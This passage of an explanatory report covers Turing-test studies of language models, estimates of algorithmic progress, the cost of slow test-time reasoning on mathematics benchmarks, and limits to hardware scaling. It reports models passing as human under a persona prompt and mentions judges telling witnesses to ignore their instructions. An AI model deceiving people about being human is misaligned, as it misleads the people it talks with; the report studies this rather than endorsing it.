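| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
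|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26 | 47 | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | – |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 17 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | – |

GPT-4.5 with the persona won 73 per cent of its games overall. Turing's 1950 forecast set the standard at 30 per cent. GPT-4.5 and Llama met that standard overall even without the persona, with 36 and 38 per cent, though both fell just short with the undergraduates. Turing's date was about 25 years too early. He also expected a machine to need 125 megabytes of storage, and Llama, at one byte per weight, takes up over 3,000 times that.

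The first programs to pass the test could have replied faster than they did. The researchers delayed each message according to its length and the length of the message before it, so that the program seemed to be reading and typing. McDermott had given his imaginary program pauses for the same reason.

### Objections to the experiments

Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if the judges did no better than chance, a result that careless judges would also produce. They included ELIZA to check for this. The judges identified the human in 77 per cent of the games against ELIZA, so they were paying at least some attention. But failing to detect a difference is weaker evidence than showing that there is none. Llama with the persona won 49 of its 108 games against undergraduates, and a simple 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 36 to 55 per cent, so its true rate could have been well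 below half. GPT-4.5 avoids this problem because it won significantly more than half its games in both groups.

Judges who choose the machine as the human 73 per cent of the time are not treating the two witnesses as indistinguishable. Jones and Bergen answer that some people also seem more human than others when they chat with strangers. They suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

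The persona made a large difference, so the models may have passed by using slang and lower-case letters. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. Superficial tricks would also have to beat a real person's conversation about half the time. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that requires. The slow machine is usually imagined as able to work this out without a prompt.

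The judges didn't test much of what Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They were most often right when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but few tried either. Some took ELIZA for the human because it was rude and they expected an AI to be polite. A machine can therefore win by not behaving as the judge expects a machine to behave, and those expectations will change as people get used to chatbots.

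Five minutes was also short. The replication tripled the time, and the median conversation grew to 22 messages, but the judges still did no better than chance against either language model. GPT-5's advantage over the human witnesses was only marginally significant. McDermott's hour-long test, with about fifty exchanges, would be considerably harder. Jones and Bergen recommend trying tests that long, as well as expert judges, practice and rewards for correct answers. They found no sign that judges who said they knew more about language models did better, but those judges were not necessarily experts.

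### Rapaport on whether machines have passed

In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) argues that there are many Turing tests, not one, and that they resemble Turing's game more or less closely. It would be better to ask whether a system consistently passes many of them with many judges. The answer depends heavily on the judge. A "credulous" judge has a friendly conversation and either cannot tell the system from a person or doesn't care to. An "incredulous" judge is an expert who probes for weaknesses and compares the system with an ideally intelligent human.

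He concludes that language models have passed only with credulous judges, including the millions of people who ask them questions and accept the answers. He lists 18 features that an incredulous judge might look for in a machine, including the ability to make and follow its own plans, act without a prompt, care about the truth and use a model of the world. He thinks current models have some of these and lack many.

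This list is the weaker part of his argument. Several of the sources he cites for what models cannot do date from 2023, and he admits that models improve so fast that some items may already be out of date. His incredulous judge also sets a higher standard than Turing did. The slow machine only has to converse as well as a person, and many people make poor plans and say things that aren't true. A fairer strict test would let experts ask anything but keep an ordinary person as the other witness. We can't tell from Jones and Bergen's experiments who would win it.

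Rapaport does not think the judge needs to know how the machine works. If the output is good enough, he thinks it does not matter whether the process behind it is reasoning or "donkey work", a phrase from the 1952 BBC discussion. Block takes the opposite view. Rapaport's main concern, however, is practical. People already treat these systems as intelligent, and he thinks they should check what the systems tell them, as they should check what other people tell them.

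### How much came from better methods

Training compute grew and algorithms improved during the years these systems appeared. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same result. If a method needs a third as much, it has the same effect as tripling the hardware.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 in seven years, or by half every 16 months. They measured this on a single test of image recognition.

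Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected over 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023 for *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted a formula like Hoffmann and colleagues', but let each weight and each token count for more in later years. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. But they attributed most of the improvement in performance to more compute, and only 5 to 40 per cent to better algorithms.

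Because the gains compound, the two ends of that interval give very different totals. Over eleven years, halving every 14 months reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 700, compared with nearly 90 million for halving every five months.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced the gain. They took the earlier estimate to mean a total improvement of about 22,000 times from 2012 to 2023. When they removed important innovations one at a time from small models, they could account for less than a factor of 10. They estimated that other innovations in the literature would contribute less than another factor of 10, which left most of the supposed progress unexplained.

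Researchers found much of the gain by comparing methods at different scales. A transformer's loss fell faster with extra compute than that of an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, so the transformer's advantage kept growing. After extrapolating to large models, the researchers could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from replacing LSTMs with transformers.

A small difference in exponents can have this effect. Suppose that an old method's loss falls as C^(−0.04) and a new method's as C^(−0.05), and that both have the same loss at some small amount of compute. If the new method then gets R times as much compute, the old one needs R^(0.05/0.04), or R^1.25, times as much to reach the same loss. The new method's advantage is therefore R^0.25, which is a factor of 10 when R is 10,000 and a factor of 100 when R is 100 million. These exponents are invented, but they show why the rate of algorithmic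 progress may depend on the size of the model.

Hoffmann and colleagues' advice about training text is another improvement of this kind. At 10^21 operations, Kaplan and colleagues would have recommended a model with 4.7 billion weights, and Hoffmann and colleagues one with 2.9 billion. By the corrected formula, choosing the smaller model saves only about a tenth of the compute. At Gopher's scale, the same formula implies that a model with a better balance of weights and text could have reached Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

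Estimates also vary with how studies measure algorithmic progress and what they count as part of it. Loss on a fixed set of articles misses improvements that make a model better at following instructions. Tests of ability include those improvements, but developers may have trained on similar questions. Only some studies count better training text as algorithmic progress. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made an informed guess that algorithmic progress was worth about a factor of four a year, but companies keep the methods behind it secret.

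Better methods and more hardware each made the other more useful, so the progress can't be divided neatly between them. The transformer would have been much less useful without large computers, which would themselves have been less useful with LSTMs. If methods improve threefold a year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, roughly what Epoch AI estimated for the largest models up to 2024, the combined gain is 13.5-fold, and methods contribute about 42 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. But that percentage assumes that each factor would have been the same without the other.

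More hardware here means more chips as well as faster ones. Chips' performance per dollar has recently grown by 49 per cent a year, which on a logarithmic scale is only about a quarter of the 4.5-fold annual growth in training compute. The rest came mostly from spending more money and running the chips for longer.

### A modern method on 1990s hardware

Suppose a researcher in 1997 had received a complete description of the transformer and how to train it. The fastest supercomputer that December could have done 4.7 × 10^19 operations in a year of uninterrupted use at perfect efficiency. That is enough to train a model with about 630 million weights on 12.6 billion tokens, at 20 tokens per weight.

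The corrected formula predicts a loss of about 2.66 for the 1997 model, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla. On average, predicting the next token would be like choosing between 14 equally likely options for the 1997 model, and between seven for Chinchilla. The 1997 model would be somewhat smaller than GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, which had 1.5 billion weights and could write several coherent paragraphs. Nothing else in 1997 could have done that, and it would have amazed people, but the model would not have passed Jones and Bergen's test.

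Finding enough text would also have been a problem. By Kaplan and colleagues' count of words and tokens, 12.6 billion tokens is about 9 billion words. The British National Corpus, a major collection that linguists finished in 1994, had 100 million words.

The difference between the computation needed to train a model and to run it is much greater for Llama 3.1 405B, which did pass. Meta reported that training it took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Generating a 50-token message takes about 4 × 10^13, so training used as much computation as generating nearly a trillion such messages.

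| Computer | Time for a 50-token message | Time to train the model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical AI research computer, 1960–1990 | 1.3 years | 1.2 million million years |
| Typical AI research computer, 1998 | 23 hours | 2,400 million years |
| Fastest supercomputer, December 1997 | 27 seconds | 800,000 years |

These times cover only the arithmetic and exclude the time needed to read the prompt. The smaller computers would have taken much longer, because they could not have held the weights in memory. The supercomputer would have had room for them, by Moravec's rule of a megabyte per MIPS. If someone had sent the finished weights back to 1997, its owners could probably have held a slow but recognisable conversation. On a typical research computer of 1998, even with enough memory, a reply of about 260 words would have taken a week. That is almost exactly the slow machine this report considers,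 though the computers of the time could not have produced the weights.

Researchers in 1997 would also have struggled to discover that the method was worth pursuing. The largest runs in one of Hoffmann and colleagues' sets of experiments used 3 × 10^21 operations, and each would have occupied the 1997 supercomputer for more than sixty years. An ordinary researcher would have had to test a transformer thousands of times smaller than Chinchilla. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a transformer of that size would have had only a small advantage over the LSTM, which first appeared in a journal in 1997. A researcher who tried both might have seen little difference and reasonably gone back to the LSTM.

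## Present systems that spend hours or days on an answer

Language models can reply within seconds, but developers now also let them work for hours or days on a single hard question. The extra time goes into longer reasoning, repeated attempts, or rounds of work and checking. More hardware shortens the wait if several processors can share the work, and otherwise only allows more attempts. In recent tests on research mathematics, the cost per solved problem ranged from about $5 to more than $40,000, depending on the problems, the system and whether the total included failures.

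### Longer reasoning

A language model does about the same amount of computation for each token it writes. If it has to answer in its first token, it must solve the whole problem with that amount. If it writes out intermediate steps first, it can use each result in the next step, as people do when they do long division on paper. Writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes roughly 10,000 times as much computation as writing a one-token answer.

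Models learn to use this computation well through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a reward, such as reasoning that led to a correct answer. OpenAI researchers told Scientific American that they had also let a model work for hours on competition mathematics before answering, with "surprising gains".

A model writes its reasoning one token at a time, so faster memory shortens the wait. Past a certain point, however, adding chips only allows more chains of reasoning to run at once.

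Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested models on very easy questions surrounded by distractions. One question was how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, with irrelevant statements about probability added. The answer was always two. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent as its reasoning grew longer. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent in its shortest answers to 30 per cent in its longest.

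The result for R1 is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length, but a model may write a long answer because it is already confused, in which case stopping it earlier would not have helped. When they instead told the models how much to reason, R1 did not show the same steep fall, although Claude Opus 4 still got worse. They also designed the tasks to expose this kind of failure. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned.

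Training can change whether longer reasoning makes a model more accurate. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that a model that takes sound as input became much less accurate when it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning as well as correct answers, its accuracy rose with the length of its reasoning, to a peak of 76.5 per cent. A version that also learned to avoid needless reasoning was slightly more accurate, at 77.1 per cent, and used only 35 to 40 tokens, which a typical chat service would produce in two to four seconds.

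### Many attempts

A model can also try the same problem many times. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Raising this to 95 per cent takes 299 attempts.

If each attempt lasts 15 hours, one computer needs about two months to make 100 attempts, while 100 computers need only 15 hours. A thousand computers would also take 15 hours, but they could make 1,000 attempts, at least one of which would almost certainly succeed. Adding computers shortens the wait only until each planned attempt has its own computer, after which more computers only allow more attempts in the same time.

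The 63 per cent is useful only if someone can recognise the successful attempt. A person who picks one of the 100 answers at random has a 1 per cent chance of getting a correct one, the same as with a single attempt. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts 1 per cent of wrong ones. Among 100 answers, it will on average accept about one that is correct and one that is wrong, so an accepted answer is right only about half the time. Taking the most common answer works well when the model is usually right, but an answer that turns up once in a hundred attempts will rarely be the most common.

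The chance of success also varies greatly from problem to problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, a model from 2025, solved six of 48 very hard mathematics problems in each of two runs. Four of the six were the same in both runs, so it solved eight different problems in total. If every problem had had the same one-in-eight chance of being solved in each run, the expected total would have been about eleven.

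### Agents that work and check in turn

An agent, in this sense, is a model that a program calls repeatedly, letting the model use tools and see the results. In mathematics, one of the most useful tools is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step.

1. The model writes a proof in Lean.
2. Lean checks it and reports any errors.
3. The model reads the errors and revises the proof.
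4. The program repeats the cycle until Lean accepts the proof or the budget runs out.

Lean does the job of recognising success, provided that the statement it checks means what mathematicians think it means.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus runs several such agents in parallel. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind claims AI progress* reports that it proved or disproved 9 of 353 open statements based on problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. A Russian news article, *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026), puts the cost at a few hundred dollars per solved problem. It adds that a simple agent, which only alternated between writing and checking, later solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest ones. The more elaborate system therefore seems mainly to have saved money, though a comparison on nine problems it had already solved is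 poor evidence about the rest.

Several agents can finish a long job sooner than one if they can work on different parts of it at the same time. Anthropic used dozens of Claude agents to translate Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that Lean could check. They took 11 days and wrote about six billion tokens. A single agent writing 10 to 20 tokens per second, a typical speed for chat services, would have needed between 10 and 19 years.

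The work was easy to divide because the finished proof contained about 29,500 intermediate theorems, many of which different agents could prove separately. But several early attempts failed when the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform with a shared graph of the theorems, which showed what each theorem depended on and helped them decide what to prove next. Without this graph, adding more agents would not have helped much.

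A longer effort followed in November 2026, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. He worked with Claude, and the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers. The work reportedly took about six weeks, and Business Today's *167 year old maths puzzle* describes Alpöge as guiding it. The result therefore shows what a mathematician and a model can do together in that time, which may be much more than the model could do alone.

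Large groups of agents aren't always necessary. noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, a company blog post, describes ten thousand agents exchanging intermediate results on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A month later, OpenAI published hundreds of other mathematical results. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, almost all of them came from a single agent and a single prompt.

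### The FrontierMath Erdős test

Company announcements usually leave out failed attempts, so they don't show how often a system succeeds on a given budget. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test that measures this. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 open conjectures that he considered especially difficult and interesting. He required each to be important enough that a solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The agents had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human help or internet access. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours, whichever came first.

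Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported the results on 1 September. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It disproved one conjecture in 15 hours for $218 and proved another in 16 hours for $247. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Astra's failed attempts ended when the money ran out, well before 72 hours. Its successful attempts, including those in later trials, cost about $16 an hour on average, and at that rate the $300 limit would last about 19 hours. The failed attempts actually cost between $545 and $572, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices and the software charged for it at the price of an older model, about half the true price. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the score by excluding a third solution, which had cost $405. The software had also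 shown Astra a balance that was too high under the $300 limit, so Astra might have worked differently with accurate information.

They then made more attempts with larger budgets and different settings. These were less systematic, but they show what repetition can achieve.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
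| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Astra also made 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures, between two and five on each, and solved none. Repetition helped with problems 1, 548 and 571, which Astra could solve only sometimes. We can't tell how many of the remaining problems are similar. If each of the 172 attempts had had a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of all of them failing would have been about 18 per cent. Some of these problems might therefore be solved with hundreds of attempts. At that success rate, a 95 per cent chance of solving a problem would take 299 attempts, which at $300 each would cost about $90,000.

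Problem 74 also shows that parallel attempts can shorten the wait even when every attempt eventually succeeds. Its six solutions took 5, 6, 8, 12, 15 and 19 hours, an average of nearly 11. Someone who started all six at once could have stopped after 5 hours, when the first succeeded. That would have halved the average wait but cost about $430, compared with an average of $159 for a single attempt, assuming that each attempt spent money at a steady rate. This is only a rough illustration because the six attempts did not all use the same settings.

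Better models have since solved more of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page tracking the test, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, counting solutions from anyone, with or without AI. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's October release. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result in that release took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chat service. The Erdős problems may have taken longer than average, and OpenAI's measure is hard to compare with Epoch's costs in dollars. But a new model may solve a problem that an older one has worked on for days without success.

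### What each solved problem costs

Published costs differ by a factor of thousands, partly because only some include failed attempts. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results on mathematical problems where, by its account, there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits them to an internal version of Astra. The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, or $200 per result. At Astra's later prices, about twice as high, each result would have cost about $400. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that the published records give a working time of one week, and that the $2,000 excludes training and human work.

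An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* objected that the figure also ignores problems the model tried and failed to solve. He compared it to counting only the price of the winning lottery ticket. The mathematician Terence Tao had warned in January that people rarely report failures, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. He estimated that AI tools could solve only 1 or 2 per cent of the open Erdős problems with little human help.

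Failed attempts can greatly raise the cost per solved problem. In Epoch's results, the cheapest solution to problem 74 cost $47, but all the attempts on all the problems cost over $220,000, or over $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Counting only the official run, at $300 per attempt, the cost was about $10,000 per solved problem.

First Proof (2026), a non-profit project, tested easier problems in October. Mathematicians had already solved its ten research questions in their own work, with solutions of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours. Astra alone solved seven questions for $36, or about $5 per solved question. ProofCouncil, a program that calls Astra many times and checks its work, solved nine for $1,888, or about $210 per solved question.

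| System and test | Solved | Attempts included in the cost | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra alone (First Proof) | 7 of 10 | All | $5 |
| ProofCouncil (First Proof) | 9 of 10 | All | $210 |
| Internal version of Astra (OpenAI) | 10, out of an unstated number | Successes only | $200 at Sol's prices |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 9 of 353 | Successes only | A few hundred dollars |
| Astra, official run (Adamczewski and Bloom) | 2 of 68 | All, at $300 each | $10,000 |
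| Astra, all attempts (Adamczewski and Bloom) | 5 of 68 | All | $44,000 |

The figures for AlphaProof Nexus exclude failures. If it had spent $300 on each of the 353 statements, each of its nine successes would have cost about $12,000, close to Epoch's $10,000. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine solved statements came from only seven problems, of which it unambiguously resolved only four.

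These studies give conflicting evidence about whether elaborate programs around a model are worth their cost. In First Proof's test, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra alone but cost $1,852 more, or $926 per extra solution. AlphaProof Nexus, however, was cheaper than a simple agent on the hardest problems. Adamczewski and Bloom mention a test on other open conjectures in which agents with a library of papers, or with memory and the ability to delegate work, did no better than a basic agent. Extra coordination may waste money on problems the model can solve alone and save money on harder ones, but none of these tests varied the difficulty enough to tell.

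Spending more doesn't make up for a weak model. First Proof also tested a system built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download. The system cost about $2,000 and solved nothing. Better models are making successful answers cheaper. In First Proof's previous test, the OpenAI model solved five problems for $117, or about $23 each, and ProofCouncil solved seven for $3,200. The problems were different, so the drop from $23 to $5 per solved problem is only a rough measure of progress.

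### Checking the answers

Most of these examples come from mathematics, where Lean can distinguish a correct proof from a convincing mistake. Without Lean, checking can take more human effort than running the model. First Proof brought in thirty reviewers for two days to grade the answers to ten questions, and its costs per problem exclude their time. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), where it published its attempts at an earlier set of the project's problems.

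Translating a proof into Lean used to take even longer. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to translate OpenAI's 166-page proof about fluid flow, which OpenAI verified in 17 hours. The estimate starts from 40 hours per textbook page and assumes that a research page takes 20 times as long. Even if it is ten times too high, automatic translation has removed a major obstacle to running many attempts.

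Lean can also make a correct solution harder to produce. Epoch AI mentions an 18-page proof that took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on an earlier result that nobody had translated into Lean. An agent with $300 might find the right argument and then run out of money translating it, so Astra's score may understate its mathematical ability.

A Lean check does not settle everything either. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, which found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, though a different one from the paper's. OpenAI has also announced a 1,147-page proof about the mathematics of particle physics but has not released it. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with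 it and wants to be convinced it is correct.

In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz 2026), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind such results should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. Understanding AI considers the possibility that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. These views are compatible, since no software can check a wedding plan the way Lean checks a mathematical proof.

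Conversation is also hard to test. A model could write 100 replies to a grieving friend, but choosing the best one requires the same judgement as writing it well. If the slow machine had that judgement, it might spend its week writing 60,000 candidate replies, at ten seconds each, and then choose one. With 60,000 computers, it could write them all in ten seconds and would then need only the time to choose.

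### When a slow system is practical

A system is practical for a task if its answers arrive while they still matter, cost less than they are worth, and are reliable enough to act on. Strength in one of these respects can sometimes offset weakness in another. A cheap but unreliable system, for example, may be useful if someone can check its answers and try again when they are wrong.

Let c be the cost of one attempt, k the cost of checking it, and p the probability that it succeeds. If attempts are independent and the check is reliable, the average cost of a correct answer is

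(c + k)/p

This comes to $10,200 when c is $300, k is close to zero and p is 2/68, as in Epoch's official run. The user would need 34 attempts on average. At 19 hours each, these would take nearly a month in sequence, or less than a day in parallel. This calculation suits a mathematician who would accept a solution to any of the 68 problems. The cost of solving a particular one would be much higher or lower depending on the problem, since Astra solved problem 74 every time and never solved most of the others.

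If nobody can check the answer, the user has to act on it and accept the risk. Let V be the value of a correct answer and L the loss from acting on a wrong one. The expected gain is

pV − (1 − p)L − c

For example, suppose a system gives correct advice 95 per cent of the time, correct advice saves $100, and wrong advice costs $5,000. The user loses $155 on average even if the advice is free and immediate. Faster or cheaper hardware would not make this system practical, because it would need to be right more than 98 per cent of the time.

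The longest acceptable wait depends on the task. In spoken conversation, the gap between turns is typically about a fifth of a second, and a pause of a second or more can suggest reluctance or trouble. People who type to each other tolerate longer pauses, but few would keep up a casual chat at one message a week. The 27 hours that Astra took to disprove Erdős problem 1 made no practical difference, because the problem had been open since 1931.

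Part of the wait can also be hidden. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* suggests that while a user is typing, a system could prepare responses to the messages they are most likely to send. This might hide a minute of reasoning, but it would not help the slow machine much, because typing a message takes far less time than the machine needs to reply.

### What a week of computing costs

At the average of $16 an hour for Astra's successful attempts, a week of continuous work would cost about $2,700. If a slow machine cost the same to run and took a week per reply, a chat of twenty replies would cost about $53,000. A person paid $36 an hour costs ten cents for a ten-second reply, so each of the machine's replies would cost about 27,000 times as much. At that cost per reply, the machine would probably be uneconomical even if it replied instantly.

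The cost depends on why the machine is slow. If it needs one rented AI chip at an assumed $3 an hour, a week costs about $500, and eight chips cost about $4,000. If it is an ordinary language model reading its weights from a slow disk, its owner could run it at home. A 100-watt computer uses about 17 kilowatt-hours in a week, which costs $3.40 at 20 cents each. Serving many users at once can also reduce the price. If the $2,700 machine could handle a thousand conversations at the same time on the same hardware, each reply would cost $2.70, but every user would still wait a week.

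Even at $3.40, the slow machine would have few uses. It takes a week to answer any ordinary message, and it writes about as well as a person does in conversation, so most people can get a reply that good sooner from a friend. Astra's 15 hours on problem 74 were worth the wait because mathematicians had not managed to solve it, and Astra answers ordinary messages in less time than that.

If a computer carried out every step 60,000 times faster, the slow machine would reply in ten seconds and become an ordinary chatbot. Astra would solve problem 74 in about a second, so a user could get new research during a conversation.

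## Whether more hardware alone would reach human-level AI

More hardware alone would probably not be enough to reach human-level AI. Training compute can't keep growing at its recent rate for another ten years, and learning to predict text brings diminishing returns. By 2026 models had acquired several abilities that sceptics had said they would lack. But their developers had changed training methods and software as well as buying more chips, so nobody has tested what hardware would do by itself.

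### What "alone" means

The strong claim is that more computation would be enough to reach human-level AI even if methods and kinds of data stayed as they are. Under that condition, a company could still build larger models, train them on more text of the same kind, and let them reason for longer, but it could not adopt a new network design or start collecting data from robots. The weaker claim is that more hardware will be enough if research also continues.

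AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019), a list of published arguments, defines current methods less strictly, as those that people already know and that involve no "qualitatively new ideas". On that definition, today's language models might count as products of 2019 methods, since researchers already had transformers and reinforcement learning. But someone could reasonably argue that training a model to reason was a new idea. People might therefore still disagree about the strong claim after human-level AI had arrived.

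Sutton's advice to look for methods that make good use of computation supports only the weaker claim. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, two of the best-known critics of language models, reject the strong claim but think other methods could succeed. Researchers often call the goal artificial general intelligence (AGI) but define it in different ways.

### Whether computation can keep growing

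Training compute for the largest models grew about 4.5-fold a year up to 2024, while chips' performance per dollar has recently grown by 49 per cent a year. To keep up that pace without longer training runs, a company has to triple its spending per run every year. If the largest run costs $1 billion in 2026, the largest run would cost about $250 billion in 2031 and $63 trillion in 2036, more than half of what the world economy now produces in a year.

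Electricity sets a similar limit. Suppose that the run uses 100,000 chips and 200 megawatts, and that each year's chips do 40 per cent more work for the same power. After five years the run would need 34 million chips and 69 gigawatts. Within nine years it would need more electricity than the world now generates. These starting figures are round numbers, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. If the run started with a tenth of the power, it would reach the limit only two years later.

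*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, an online essay, considers what happens if spending on AI stops rising as a share of the economy. It estimates that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 3 a year and better hardware by 1.4. Together they multiply it by 4.2 a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years, so the essay predicts that abilities will keep growing immensely. This is a weaker claim than saying hardware alone would be enough, because it also relies on better algorithms. If algorithms stopped improving, a tenfold increase would take 6.8 years.

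From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each model took roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Another increase of that size would take about three years with better hardware and algorithms, but nearly 14 years with better hardware alone.

The essay's factor of 3 may not last. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older networks grew with the amount of compute. If the gains from other algorithmic improvements also grow with compute, slower hardware growth will slow measured algorithmic progress too.

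A defender of the strong claim could accept all these limits, because the claim is about what enough computation would achieve, not when anyone could afford it. But anyone forecasting the next few decades has to take them into account.

### Whether text will run out

Larger models need more training text. Llama 3.1 405B's training compute implies that it trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated in 2024, with wide uncertainty, that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, about 19 times as much as Llama used. If model size and training text grow in equal proportion, developers could use about 370 times as much compute before they ran out of new text. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, they would reach that limit in about four years.

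Running out may matter less than it seems, because predicting text better has little left to offer by the usual measure. The corrected version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives these losses:

| Model | Predicted loss |
|---|---|
| Llama's size and amount of text | 1.893 |
| Unlimited size, 300 trillion tokens | 1.828 |
| Unlimited size and unlimited text | 1.817 |

An infinitely large computer with infinite text would therefore reduce the loss by only 4 per cent. The formula comes from much smaller models and a different collection of text, so the third decimal place means little.

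Nobody knows which abilities that last 4 per cent contains. Most tokens are easy to predict, and someone who understood a difficult proof might predict only a few words on each page better than other readers. A model could gain that understanding while its average loss hardly changed. Chinchilla did much better than Gopher on exams, although its predicted loss was only slightly lower.

Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts instead of from what people have written, so more computation produces more training examples. The philosopher Toby Ord, who studies the returns to computation in AI, argues that this method is running out of gains that take little computation.

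### Ord's argument for a slowdown

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Ord says that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. This matches the power law that Kaplan and colleagues found for predicting text. His argument about reinforcement learning starts from charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model.

1. When o1 did 100 times as much reasoning per answer, its score on a school mathematics competition rose from about 20 to 80 per cent.
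2. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33 to 66 per cent. That is roughly half the gain, so the full gain would take 10,000 times as much.
3. Using ten times as much reinforcement learning therefore helps about as much as letting the model reason three times as long.
4. This was a bargain while reinforcement learning used very little compute compared with pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. It stops being one when the two stages cost about the same.

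The total compute used in training shows why. Suppose pretraining uses 1 unit of compute and reinforcement learning uses r units, so the total is 1 + r. By Ord's reasoning, each row of the table gives roughly the same improvement.

| Increase in r | Total cost before | Total cost after | Total multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 1 to 10 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 |
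| 10 to 100 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 |

Ord estimates that a gain as large as the one between two generations of GPT would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. His example is xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, which was trained on 200,000 GPUs and used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. To get that gain, xAI would have to replace every GPU with five data centres the size of the original. Training would then use as much electricity as the world generates in five years.

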